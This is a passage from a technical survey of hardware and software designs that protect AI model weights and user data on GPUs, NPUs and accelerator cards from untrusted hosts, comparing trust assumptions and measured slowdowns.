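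Protecting a job from the secure world's operating system requires extra hardware, because that system can normally read the job's memory. StrongBox blocks this access with the stage-2 tables that secure EL2 provides. No development board had secure EL2, so the team tested the defence in Arm's simulator. They estimated its speed using the normal world's equivalent, which slowed a set of processor benchmarks by 0.14 per cent on average. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured a larger slowdown from stage-2 translation on the Rockchip chip, 2.0 per cent on average and up to 9.8 per cent for typical phone tasks. The boards and benchmarks differ, but the Rockchip measurement is closer to what a phone user would notice.

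StrongBox protects whoever submits a job but does not check whether that person may use a particular model. The monitor could make that check just before it writes the start command, because Linux can no longer start the GPU by then. The device's manufacturer would have to install this change, because the monitor is part of the firmware. The design also assumes that no hypervisor is running, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for cloud GPUs, which have their own memory.

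### CAGE: replacing an empty job with the real one

Wang, Lu and colleagues adapt this approach to Arm's newer architecture in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*. Their design, CAGE, keeps the user's data in a realm and the checking code in the root world's monitor. Its security does not depend on any operating system or hypervisor in the normal or secure world. It also gives realms a safe way to use an accelerator, which basic CCA lacks.

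The host's driver first prepares a stub, a job with the right structure but no sensitive data. The stub contains the program, the settings and a page table. Its data buffers hold only descriptions, such as the size of each buffer. The driver queues the stub like any other job.

When the stub's turn comes, the monitor builds the real job. It checks a signature that covers the program, the descriptions and the order of execution, then creates buffers in the realm's memory and fills them with the user's data. It also checks the driver's page-table entries for double or illegal mappings and copies them into a new table, where the data entries point to the real buffers. Once other software can no longer access the registers, program and settings, the monitor replaces the stub's buffer pointers, checks for hidden jobs and starts the accelerator. The results stay in the realm. The driver handles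 encrypted data in StrongBox but does not need to handle the data in CAGE.

The accelerator still has to read the realm's memory, which basic CCA forbids. CAGE allows this by keeping separate granule tables for the processor, the accelerator and other devices. The processor's table lists the accelerator's registers as root memory, so only the monitor can use them. The accelerator's table lists the current realm's data as normal memory, the only kind the accelerator may read, and blocks every other realm. The accelerator can therefore access memory that Linux cannot. When another realm uses the accelerator, the monitor switches to that realm's table.

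CAGE also supports a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reprogrammable circuits, on a PCIe card. The card has its own memory, which the granule tables do not cover. The monitor therefore controls the FPGA's registers for the whole life of the application. Before releasing the registers, it clears the memory the application used.

The GPU version takes 1,301 lines of code, and FPGA support adds another 140. The measured slowdown was 9.61 to 16.30 per cent. The designers tested on Arm's simulator, which has the CCA features, and on a Juno R2 board, which predates them. The slowdown figures are therefore estimates for a future chip.

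### CRONUS: a partition for each accelerator

StrongBox and CAGE put their checks in the most privileged software on the machine, where a bug would endanger everything else. CRONUS, a design for servers, instead divides the secure side into partitions, one for each accelerator, including discrete GPUs and NPUs. It protects GPU computation with the stage-2 translation of secure EL2, according to Wang, Deng and colleagues, who use the same mechanism to confine OP-TEE.

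The stage-2 tables keep a fault in one partition from spreading. If the GPU's driver crashes or an attacker takes it over, the NPU can keep running, because the GPU's partition has no mappings to the NPU partition's memory and the processor blocks any attempt to read or write there. The IOMMU has to set the same limits for DMA, since a compromised driver could otherwise have the GPU read the NPU's data.

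Shared buffers are harder to protect. If the GPU's partition fails while the NPU's partition is sending it data, the secure side has to revoke both partitions' access to the shared pages before reusing them. Otherwise, the NPU's partition might keep writing secrets into memory that has been reassigned.

### ASGARD: moving the whole driver into a virtual machine

Moon and colleagues avoid rewriting the driver by running it unchanged in a protected virtual machine, together with the model. They built their system, ASGARD, for the RK3588S, a Rockchip chip with an NPU, by extending Android's pKVM hypervisor. A small, trusted part of pKVM runs at EL2 and enforces isolation, while a larger, untrusted part stays in the host's Linux kernel and manages resources. The designers do have to trust the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. A hypervisor in the normal world therefore controls the accelerator,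 but the secure world must still be trusted because it can read normal-world memory.

During start-up, before untrusted software can interfere, the trusted part of the hypervisor takes control of the IOMMUs and the registers that reset the NPU. The virtual machine starts only if the model's provider has signed the machine's image. The machine then proves its identity to the provider, receives the model over an encrypted channel and stores an encrypted copy for later use.

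To use the NPU, the virtual machine calls the hypervisor, which gives it access to the device registers and sets the NPU's IOMMU to let the device access the virtual machine's memory. Only one virtual machine can use the NPU at a time. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor withdraws this access and resets the device. The host can reclaim the NPU or the memory at any moment, but the hypervisor wipes the memory before returning it.

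A virtual machine with its own Linux kernel could easily make the TCB very large, so much of ASGARD's engineering goes into shrinking it. The trusted part of pKVM has about 12,000 lines, and the new IOMMU driver adds 2,000. Another 13,000 lines, which manage power and clocks, stay in the untrusted host. On most hardware, control over power and clocks might let the host switch off the IOMMU while the NPU keeps running with unfiltered memory access. On this chip, the IOMMU and NPU share a power supply and clock, so switching off one also switches off the other. Anyone who moves ASGARD to another chip would have to check this again.

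The hypervisor opens the virtual machine's whole memory to the NPU rather than offering calls to open single buffers. This exposes nothing new because everything in that memory already belongs to one application. Inside the virtual machine, the team switched off 471 of the 915 options in a kernel that Google had already optimised for size. This and other cuts shrank the kernel from 17.5 to 7.9 MB, and the whole image is 17.4 MB. The largest piece they could not reduce was Rockchip's own runtime and user-level driver, at 5.6 MB. Trusted operating systems on two older phones take up 1.5 and 0.21 MB, so the image is large for a TEE, though small for a Linux system. A bug in this code endangers the model in that virtual machine, but not the whole device as a bug in the monitor would.

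Interrupts are the main cause of the slowdown. Each one goes to the host first, so the processor must leave the virtual machine and return, and delivery takes 3.7 times as long as without protection. The NPU raises an interrupt whenever a network reaches an operation that only the processor can do. ASGARD groups these operations so that the processor handles several at once. For the decoder of a small language model, this reduced the interrupts from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9 to 3.3 per cent. An object-detection network ran 1.4 per cent faster than the unprotected version, but an unprotected system could presumably use the same grouping.

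The team also compared ASGARD with ShadowNet, which disguises a model's weights and lets the host run part of the network on its accelerator. In their simulation of ShadowNet, an image classifier took 4.3 times as long as under ASGARD, mostly because of the time spent disguising and restoring the data. The tests used only small networks and a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory, so a model with several billion parameters would need a different setup.

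Because interrupts pass through the host, a hostile kernel can also fake one. The driver might then treat the NPU's work as finished and pass incomplete results to the next operation. If those results were replaced with carefully chosen values, such as 1s for a multiplication, that operation could output its raw weights. Moon and colleagues think it would be difficult to steal a complete model this way because a network has many layers, some of which cannot be inverted. They suggest that the hypervisor verify interrupts, which would close the gap.

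### TZ-LLM: a small secure driver for language models

TZ-LLM, a system by Wang, Shi and colleagues, runs the inference program in TrustZone's secure world and splits the NPU driver between the two worlds. The host's driver still manages the queue and the power settings. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines prepares the memory for protected jobs, starts the jobs and receives the interrupt when they finish. In TZ-LLM's threat model, the host's operating system, OpenHarmony with a Linux kernel, is untrusted, but the secure world's operating system is trusted.

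For each protected job, the secure driver places an empty shadow job in the ordinary driver's queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU. The secure driver then blocks Linux from the NPU's registers, redirects the NPU's interrupts, and waits for any running job to end. Only then does it let the NPU read secure memory. If it allowed this earlier, a job Linux had already started could copy the weights out.

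The host's operating system, Linux, can decide when a protected job runs but not what the job does. Before starting a job, the secure driver checks that it prepared the job itself, that the job has not already run and that the job's number is next in the sequence. Linux therefore cannot invent, repeat or reorder protected jobs. Afterwards, control of the NPU returns to the ordinary driver without a restart, which would take 32 milliseconds.

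The secure driver runs as an application, with access to the NPU's registers but not to those of other devices. The trusted operating system needed only 112 extra lines of code. The trusted computing base (TCB) also contains llama.cpp, the open-source program that runs the model, and the cryptographic library OpenSSL, so the driver is only part of the code that must work correctly.

### Decrypting the weights while the model starts

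A language model needs far more secure memory than a phone can set aside permanently. Llama-3-8B, the largest of the four test models, takes about 8 GB even with its weights compressed to 8 bits each. TZ-LLM takes this memory from Linux when the model starts and returns it later. TrustZone's filter can protect only contiguous regions, so Linux may first have to move other data.

Wang, Shi and colleagues timed a simple version of this start-up for Llama-3-8B:

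| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the program and its text tables | 2.3 seconds |
| Reserving memory for the weights | 4.2 seconds |
| Reading the encrypted weights from storage | 4.1 seconds |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.9 seconds |

With some smaller allocations, the total was 11.6 seconds. The processor then needed 164.6 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens, the short pieces of text a model works with.

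TZ-LLM shortens the wait by doing these steps in parallel. A language model uses its layers in an order known in advance, so the system can fetch the later layers while the NPU computes the earlier ones. Linux reserves a stretch of memory next to the region that is already secure and reads encrypted weights into it. The trusted operating system checks that the address adjoins the region, then extends the filter over the new memory. The inference program then decrypts the weights there. Linux does the slow work of reading files but never has access to the decrypted weights, and a checksum reveals whether Linux supplied the wrong data.

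After an answer, TZ-LLM clears memory and releases it, starting from the end of the region. If memory is plentiful, it keeps the earliest layers decrypted so that the next request can begin at once, and the later layers can load while these run. Models that use only some of their weights for each token benefit less, because TZ-LLM still loads all the weights.

The model's key is also in storage, encrypted with a hardware-protected key. The trusted operating system decrypts the model's key and gives only the inference program access to it. An access check could therefore release the key only for approved uses, although TZ-LLM itself has no licence check.

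### What TZ-LLM gains and costs

The test machine was an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board with an RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. The models had 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from three collections of conversations, summaries and phone tasks. To make the tests demanding, the team filled much of the remaining memory so that Linux had to move data at each start.

TZ-LLM compares its system with a plain TEE baseline that also keeps the model in the secure world, but cold-starts for each request and computes only on the CPU. The system reduced the time to the first token by 76.1 to 90.9 per cent and generated later tokens 0.9 to 23.2 per cent faster. Access to the NPU accounts for much of the first improvement, up to 87.2 per cent in tests with prompts of fixed length. The speedup is smaller for later tokens because the model generates them one at a time, which leaves much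 of the NPU idle.

A comparison with unprotected models is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the system. The answer depends on where the unprotected model starts:

- If it also loads its weights from storage, TZ-LLM takes 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce the first token. With fixed prompts of 128 tokens, the difference reached 55.3 per cent.
- If its weights are already in memory, the overhead was 8.1 to 21.2 per cent for the summaries and phone tasks, which have longer prompts. For the short prompts of the conversations, it was 2.5 to 3.7 times.

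TZ-LLM generated tokens after the first 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly than either. The user would hardly notice the protection during a long answer, but the wait at the start could be annoying for a short question. Keeping more layers in secure memory shortens that wait but leaves less memory for other applications.

Wang, Shi and colleagues want to stop a curious user from stealing a model on his own device, but their threat model excludes physical attacks. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and the weights stay there unencrypted while the model generates text, so an owner who can read the memory chips directly can bypass all the checks above. The researchers expect future hardware with memory encryption to close this gap.

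### Comparing the designs

The table compares each design with an unprotected system. ASGARD's figures include the grouping of operations, and the unprotected model in TZ-LLM's comparison loads from storage.

| Design | Distrusted operating system | Where the driver runs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongBox | The host's and the secure world's | Host | 4.70 to 15.26% |
| CAGE | The host's and the secure world's | Host | 9.61 to 16.30% |
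| ASGARD | The host's | Protected virtual machine | −1.36 to 6.07% |
| TZ-LLM | The host's | Split between host and secure world | 5.2 to 28.3% to the first token, then 1.3 to 4.9% |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the designs because the tests covered different work. StrongBox encrypts and decrypts data around its jobs, TZ-LLM loads gigabytes of weights for a request, and the ASGARD tests began with the model already in the virtual machine. ASGARD and TZ-LLM are the most comparable because they use nearly the same chip. ASGARD is easier to install on an existing device, since it leaves the monitor and the manufacturer's NPU software unchanged. TZ-LLM needs a secure world that the developer can modify, but it keeps most of the driver out of the TCB and can handle much larger models.

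### sNPU: isolation inside the NPU

In all four designs, the trusted side controls the accelerator from outside, so protected and ordinary jobs have to take turns. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that sharing the NPU this way slowed other applications by at most 3.8 per cent more than sharing it within the normal world. A long protected job can still delay an urgent ordinary one.

sNPU changes the NPU's hardware so that both worlds can use different parts of it at once. For this to be safe, the NPU has to enforce the boundary in its internal memory and in the network that connects its cores. The filters on main memory cannot do this, because data that moves from one core to another inside the NPU never passes through them. Trusted software then no longer has to empty the whole NPU before a protected job starts, but it still has to decide which cores and which internal memory the job may use.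 The drawback is that sNPU requires a new chip, while StrongBox, ASGARD and TZ-LLM all ran on boards that were already on sale.

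## Accelerator cards that do their own checking

A discrete accelerator card is itself a small computer. Dhar and colleagues built GUARDAIN on Huawei's Ascend 910A, an NPU with 32 cores for neural-network arithmetic and four general-purpose Arm-based cores. Another Arm-based core, the control processor, runs Linux on the card, starts the rest of the chip and receives the host's commands. The card's scheduler is part hardware and part firmware.

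A card like this can check jobs itself, so the host's processor doesn't need a TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs still depend on the host. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), their protection works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's processor shields from the host's operating system. GUARDAIN avoids this dependence, but the model owner has to worry about the card's operating system as well as the host's.

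### Separate keys for the model owner and the customer

When the Ascend card starts, the control processor checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. It also performs a measured boot, recording a cryptographic hash of the software it loads. The cloud company can't install its own firmware, but it could install an old signed version with a known bug. The card therefore sends a signed statement of its firmware version to the model owner and the customer, who should refuse to continue if the version is out of date.

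Each of them then agrees on a separate key with the card through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret that the untrusted host cannot work out from reading the messages it relays. The model owner's key, K_M, protects the weights and programs, and the customer's key, K_D, protects the questions and answers. The card keeps both keys in a security module on the chip and derives new ones for each session. In the researchers' chatbot example, the customer's browser encrypts the question before sending it.

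The two parties also need to know that they are exchanging keys with a real card. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud company runs a certificate system for this. That is awkward, because the cloud company is the party they distrust most. Certificates from the card's manufacturer would be safer.

### Checking the task list

The host still decides where each program goes in card memory, and it still writes the list of tasks. GUARDAIN lets it do both and checks the result with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short code that only someone with the right key can compute, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the message. For a model with three programs, the check works like this:

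1. The model owner encrypts the weights and programs with K_M and computes a MAC for each program: m1, m2 and m3. Another MAC fixes their order: S = MAC(K_M, m1 ‖ m2 ‖ m3), where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The customer also receives S.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the card, writes one task for each program and sends the customer the list of start addresses.
3. The customer computes P1 = MAC(K_D, start addresses) and P2 = MAC(K_D, S) and sends both to the host.
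4. The host tells the card to run the model and supplies P1. The card removes the host's memory mappings, so the host can no longer change the tasks. The scheduler then recomputes P1 from the addresses in the task list and stops if the two values differ.
5. A decryption program in the card's firmware decrypts the programs at those addresses and checks their MACs. It recomputes S and P2 from what it found, and decrypts the weights only if P2 matches.

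The customer can't tell whether the host's addresses are correct, so P1 alone proves little. P1 ensures only that the scheduler runs the same list that the decryption program checks. P2 ensures that this list contains the model owner's programs in the order the owner specified.

This stops the extra task described earlier, which copies weights into the output. Adding that task brings the list to four programs, so the card computes a different S and the check fails. A dishonest customer can't help the host pass the check, because computing S for the longer list requires K_M.

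The MACs do not cover the addresses of the data that each task reads and writes, so GUARDAIN still needs the memory manager's rule against overlapping regions. GUARDAIN also can't protect a model owner from a bug in the model's own programs. If a buggy program copies weights into the answer, the customer receives them. Dhar and colleagues leave this case out of scope.

Once the card has encrypted an answer, it overwrites the customer's input with zeros and reopens to the host only the two memory regions used for the input and the answer. The same checks work for training, which also calculates and applies corrections to the weights. The model owner compiles all these steps into one list in advance, and the card checks the complete list.

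### Where the time goes

GUARDAIN hardly slows down a large model once it is running:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), input of 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, input of 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama models (7 to 13 billion parameters), all input lengths | under 0.1% |
| Training nanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, an image classifier, in batches of 256 | 0.00034% |

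Decrypting a question takes around 100 microseconds, while running one layer of a language model takes a few milliseconds. The slowdown is even smaller for longer questions, because the encryption work grows in proportion to the question's length, while the model's computation grows with the square of the length. The tests used one question at a time, and larger batches raise the slowdown slightly.

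The slowdown is greater when loading the model. GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load, although this was only about 0.17 seconds. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the host's memory mappings took about 7 seconds with ordinary 4 KB pages. With 1 GB pages, each change takes about 15 microseconds, so the delay almost disappears. Decrypting the 17.4 GB of Llama-3-8B would add about 3 seconds at the card's top speed of 6.1 GB per second. These delays hardly matter to a cloud service that keeps one model loaded all day, but a service that often switches models faces them at every switch.

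### One customer and one card

GUARDAIN allows only one model and one customer on a card at a time. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called this a significant drawback for clouds. Dhar and colleagues reply that a large language model fills most of a card's memory anyway. Llama-3-8B, for example, uses more than half of the 910A's 32 GB before processing any input.

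Sharing a model between customers would also be unsafe. A dishonest model owner could write a model that copies one customer's question into the answer sent to an accomplice, who is another customer. To prevent this, the card would have to label each page of memory with its owner and track where the data go. But the host's software manages the NPU's page tables, so the card would first have to take over managing them.

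The single-card limit is more serious for a model owner. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3-70B needs 146.9 GB, or at least five of these cards. The cards would have to encrypt everything they send one another over a 480-gigabit-per-second link. The 910A's general-purpose cores can encrypt at only about a tenth of that rate, so the card would need dedicated encryption hardware. Several cards can already work in parallel if each holds a complete copy of the model, but GUARDAIN cannot yet protect models too big for one card, which include the most valuable ones.

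Huawei's researchers will not release the source code, and their security analysis is informal. Outsiders can judge the protocol from the paper, but they can't check whether the firmware implements it correctly.

### A secure world for the card's own processor

GUARDAIN relies on measured boot to establish trust in the card's firmware and Linux. Measured boot proves which Linux the card loaded, but that Linux may still have a bug that an attacker can exploit while it is running. An attacker who controls the host has many chances to look for one, because all the host's commands go through the control processor.

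A bug of this kind could defeat the most important step, which is removing the host's access to card memory before the weights are decrypted. The card's memory manager runs on the control processor and is the only software that can change the card's SMMU, the hardware that controls that access. An attacker who had taken over the card's Linux might tell the scheduler that the host's mappings were gone without removing them. The card would then decrypt the weights while the host could still read them.

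A secure world on the control processor could prevent this. The memory manager, the keys and the code that checks the tasks would move into the secure world, and the card's Linux would keep the work that needs no secrets, such as monitoring the hardware and receiving the host's commands. A compromised Linux could still delay a job but not open the model's memory or fake the confirmation. The model owner would have to trust much less code if the trusted operating system is closer in size to TZ-LLM's than to OP-TEE.

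As on a phone chip, the memory filters would have to cover every device that can copy memory, including the 910A's own DMA engine. The general-purpose cores that do the decryption would also have to be out of Linux's control. Even then, the model owner would have to trust the scheduler's firmware.

Dhar and colleagues don't describe such a division, and it is hard to find in published research. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, TrustZone appears only on the main processor, not in the accelerator. The closest designs are T-Edge, Ambassy and SrcTEE, which combine TrustZone with an FPGA on one chip, but in those designs the Arm processor is the host. The survey covers little of the industry's own work, so we can't tell from it whether any manufacturer runs a trusted operating system on a commercial card.

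### Graphcore's security chip on the board

The checks can also run on a different chip from the code that operates the card. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental version for Graphcore's AI processor, the IPU. The design, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), adds a microcontroller called the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU) to the board and encryption engines to the IPU itself.

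The IPU has a trusted mode in which the host can't reach its memory or configuration registers; only the CCU and the board's existing control chip can. Leaving trusted mode requires a reset that also wipes the keys and the memory. The hardware shuts out the host as soon as the CCU switches the IPU into trusted mode, whereas the Huawei card relies on software to remove the host's access correctly every time.

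Vaswani and colleagues demonstrate ITX with a training job for several parties who don't trust one another:

1. The model developer compiles the job on a separate, trusted computer and encrypts the finished programs. The data owners encrypt their data with keys of their own.
2. The CCU waits until no transfers are running, switches the IPU to trusted mode, wipes its memory and signs a report of its configuration and the planned job.
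3. Each party checks the report and, if satisfied, sends its key to the CCU. After that, the parties can go offline.
4. The CCU loads the keys into the encryption engines and starts a small loading program on every core. The cores fetch their programs and data in blocks of up to 1 KB, which the engines decrypt and verify on the way in.
5. The IPU encrypts the trained model with a key that only the agreed recipients can obtain.

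Each block has a unique number, which the core checks against the number that should come next. If the host repeats a block or changes the order, the core raises an alarm and the CCU can end the job. The host also has no task list to tamper with, because the compiler fixes every step and transfer in advance.

Like GUARDAIN, ITX gives the whole IPU to one job, but its designers see this as an advantage because no hostile program can run next to the protected one and spy on it through shared hardware. The IPU also keeps its working data in about 900 MB of on-chip memory, where every access takes the same time, so access times reveal nothing about the data.

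Dhar and colleagues consider ITX impractical for large models because it needs extensive hardware changes and doesn't allow interactive sessions. The added circuits take up less than 1 per cent of the chip, but the manufacturer has to include them before production. The objection about sessions is stronger, because a chatbot needs to respond to new questions and Vaswani and colleagues left support for running finished models to future work. A language model with several billion parameters also doesn't fit into the 900 MB of memory on one IPU. It would need many IPUs or a constant stream of weights from outside, and ITX does not encrypt the links between IPUs.

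The largest image classifier that Vaswani and colleagues trained took 3 per cent longer with ITX (1,123 seconds instead of 1,089), which fits their claim that ITX adds less than 5 per cent to the running time. The smallest took 58 per cent longer. Nearly all the extra time went into setting up the encryption engines, and the researchers blame unfinished firmware for this. Training on the protected IPU was still 13 to 17 times as fast as on a protected AMD server processor with 48 cores in use.

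The prototype ran on a development board and used only one of the board's two IPUs. It didn't yet check the hash of the complete program after decryption, and it couldn't resume an interrupted job securely. In the full design, all the parties have to agree before a job can resume from a saved copy, but nothing guarantees that the host supplies the latest copy. If the counter for a usage limit were part of the saved state, the host could return it to an earlier value by supplying an older copy.

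Putting the CCU on a separate chip also exposes the wiring between it and the IPU. Someone with access to the board could attack this wiring, so Vaswani and colleagues have to trust it, along with the firmware of the board's control chip. They propose moving the CCU's functions onto the IPU in a later generation.

### HETEE: moving cards between two worlds

Many data centres already have cards without security features. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, a design that protects such cards with a separate computer called the security controller. A PCIe switch connects the host, the controller and the cards. The controller configures the switch, so it controls who can access each card.

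The host uses a card as usual for ordinary work. When a protected job arrives, the controller disconnects the card from the host, resets it to erase whatever the last program left behind, and connects to it. The host sends the controller the job's program and data, encrypted and signed. The controller decrypts them and runs the job with its own operating system and drivers. The host's operating system can still observe how long a job takes, but little else.

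The reset has to work even if the last program on the card was malicious. Zhu and colleagues argue that it does on typical GPUs, because firmware controls the card and a program running there can't block the reset. They found this method worked on two NVIDIA cards of the time, the Tesla M40 and the GTX Titan X. A card that boots its own Linux is harder to clean, because erasing its working memory would not remove a modified operating system from permanent storage. The controller would also have to verify the card's software.

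HETEE adds a lot of code to the trusted computing base (TCB) because the controller needs the complete driver and runtime library for each type of card. Data travel unencrypted between the controller and the cards, so Zhu and colleagues put both in a tamper-resistant box. In tests on a partial prototype, throughput fell by 12.34 per cent on average for running neural networks and 9.87 per cent for training them.

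According to *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022), the central controller limits HETEE to a single rack of about 60 nodes and can become a bottleneck even there, because it has to encrypt and decrypt all their data. But of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues survey, HETEE is the only one they classify as being for machines where neither the processor nor the card has any protection of its own.

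### ccAI: filtering the traffic to one card

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler controller that runs no drivers. It sits between the PCIe bus and the card and inspects every packet, the unit in which PCIe carries commands and data. Each packet's header contains its type, sender and destination address. The controller blocks packets from unauthorized senders, decrypts sensitive data on the way to the card and encrypts the results on the way back.

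The driver and the application run unchanged in a confidential virtual machine on the host. A small added program, the adaptor, encrypts data there before it enters the bus. Since all these cards use PCIe, the same controller works with cards from different manufacturers. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested it with three NVIDIA GPUs, a GPU from the Chinese company Enflame and an NPU from Tenstorrent. Language models ran 0.05 to 5.67 per cent slower.

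ccAI is easier to add to an existing cloud than HETEE, because users don't have to rewrite their applications. In return, it needs a host processor that supports confidential virtual machines, and a flaw in that processor's protection would expose the model before it reached the controller. ccAI also assumes that the card's firmware is free of malicious code. The controller can stop a hostile host from reaching the card, but it can't see what the card's own software does with the decrypted weights.

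The four designs place their trust as follows:

| Design | Where the checks run | Host TEE needed | What the user must trust on the card | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDAIN | The card's own processors | No | Firmware and Linux | Under 0.1% for Llama models, after loading |
| ITX | A security chip on the board | No | Firmware of two control chips, and the wiring | 3 to 58% for training |
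| HETEE | A separate computer | No | Firmware that resets the card fully | 12.34% for running models, 9.87% for training |
| ccAI | A filter in front of the card | Yes | All firmware | 0.05 to 5.67% |

For a model owner whose customer keeps the card on his own premises, GUARDAIN and ITX are the better starting points. In HETEE and ccAI, the controller holds the keys, so the customer would gain nothing just by unplugging the ordinary card from it. But he could tap the connection between the controller and the card, where the weights travel unencrypted. GUARDAIN decrypts the weights only inside the accelerator package, and ITX only inside the IPU.

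### SecNPU: checking memory without the host

GUARDAIN is fast partly because it leaves the weights unencrypted in the card's memory. Designs that encrypt this memory have to verify each block whenever the NPU reads it, and some send part of that work to the host's processor. *SecNPU*, by Peng, Yang and colleagues, reports simulations in which this communication with the host took up about 40 per cent of the time a language model needed to generate text.

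The NPU depends on the host's processor because the MAC for each block of data includes the block's address. When the data move to the card, their addresses change and the old MACs no longer match. SecNPU gives the NPU a small table that translates the card's addresses back into the original ones, so the old MACs still work. The NPU also has its own checking hardware, which handles 512 bytes at a time because NPUs read data in large blocks.

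SecNPU ran 1.51 times as fast as a design that leaves all the checks to the host's processor, and 1.22 times as fast as one that shares them. It was 13.3 per cent slower than an unprotected NPU. These results come from a simulator, with models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters.

Some of the gain comes from postponing checks. SecNPU transfers the MACs while the model processes the prompt and verifies the data afterwards, so the model can compute its first token from tampered data. A cautious design would hold back that token until the check is complete. SecNPU also still requires trust in the host's processor, which prepares the MACs at the start. It makes encrypted memory faster, but another part of the system has to control who may use the model.

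## NVIDIA cards paired with a confidential virtual machine

NVIDIA's GPUs verify their own firmware, as Huawei's Ascend card does, but they also depend on a confidential virtual machine on the host, which holds the user's application and the GPU driver. The user must trust the operating system inside the virtual machine, but not the host's operating system or hypervisor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system, GPU Confidential Computing, as the first commercial one of its kind. It arrived with the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* dates the preview to July 2023 and the general release to April 2024.

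The host's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that an Intel processor must support Intel's TDX technology and an AMD processor must support AMD's SEV. It also recommends SEV-SNP, a version of SEV that guards against tampering with memory.

### A virtual machine instead of a secure world

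A server can run many confidential virtual machines, each with its own key and with software that the customer chooses, so a bug in one customer's operating system doesn't endanger the others. TrustZone provides a single secure world, where trusted applications usually share an operating system.

The drawback is a large trusted computing base (TCB). Each virtual machine contains a complete operating system, usually Linux, and NVIDIA's entire kernel driver, whereas TZ-LLM needs only a small secure driver. NVIDIA's approach lets existing applications run unchanged, but a bug in the kernel or driver could expose the model.

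Unlike an accelerator on a phone chip, a data-centre GPU connects to the processor over a PCIe bus that the host controls, so the GPU itself has to block the host, and all secret data has to cross the bus encrypted. The system therefore has two roots of trust, one in the processor and one in the GPU, but they are not independent safeguards. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine is allowed to configure the GPU.

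Such an attacker may not need a bug. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many cloud companies use to manage applications, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. The researchers' system gives keys only to an application that has passed a separate check, and it disables memory dumps in the virtual machine's operating system.

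A model owner faces the same problem when someone else rents the virtual machine. The renter can normally install any software, including a program that copies the weights. The owner should therefore release the model's key only to a virtual machine that has proved it is running approved software.

### The processors on the card

Four kinds of processor on the H100 take part in the protection:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and verifies the firmware for the GPU System Processor.
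- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the card and receives commands from the kernel driver.
- The Secure Processor, SEC2, verifies and decrypts commands and wipes memory.
- The copy engines move data, and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor switches on the protected mode and signs the card's attestation report. Its engineers named the FSP in a conference talk, but its patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since users have to trust both processors.

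### From power-on to a protected session

The protected mode takes effect only after a reset of the GPU. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the start-up sequence:

1. The FSP boots from read-only code, which verifies the FSP's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip verifies this firmware too.
2. The driver places the GSP's firmware in memory that the host can also access. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature on a small loading program, which then loads and verifies the main firmware. The host can corrupt these files, but the card will then refuse to run them.
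3. The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up keys. They derive all the session keys from it, 44 of them on an H100.
4. The GPU closes most of its registers to the host, along with a protected region that takes up most of the card's memory.
5. Software in the virtual machine obtains a signed report from the GPU and compares its measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If they match, the user can put the GPU into service.

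The session keys therefore exist before the virtual machine has checked the report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives the opposite order, but Gu and colleagues traced the sequence in the driver. An encrypted connection alone doesn't show that the card is in the expected state, so the virtual machine should hold back the model until the check in step 5 succeeds.

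According to NVIDIA, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta V100. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against deliberately induced hardware faults. Hopper added measured boot and the on-chip root of trust.

### Sending a matrix to the GPU

On current NVIDIA systems, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area called a bounce buffer, which the host can also read. To send the matrix M1 from the earlier example, software in the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory and copies the result into the buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the encrypted data by DMA, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the protected region. The product, M3, returns by the same steps in reverse.

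An H100 has eight logical copy engines with four keys each. Two keys serve applications and two serve the kernel drivers, with one key in each pair for each direction. Each encryption also uses a new value, so an old message fails the check if the host resends it.

Once loaded onto an H100, the weights stay unencrypted in its memory, where the GPU's firewall keeps the host from reading them. Gu and colleagues state that data must be unencrypted for the GPU to process them. The benchmark describes GPU memory as encrypted, but it did not test the system's security. NVIDIA's threat model, like Graviton's, excludes attempts to probe the memory inside the GPU package, which are likely to destroy the chip.

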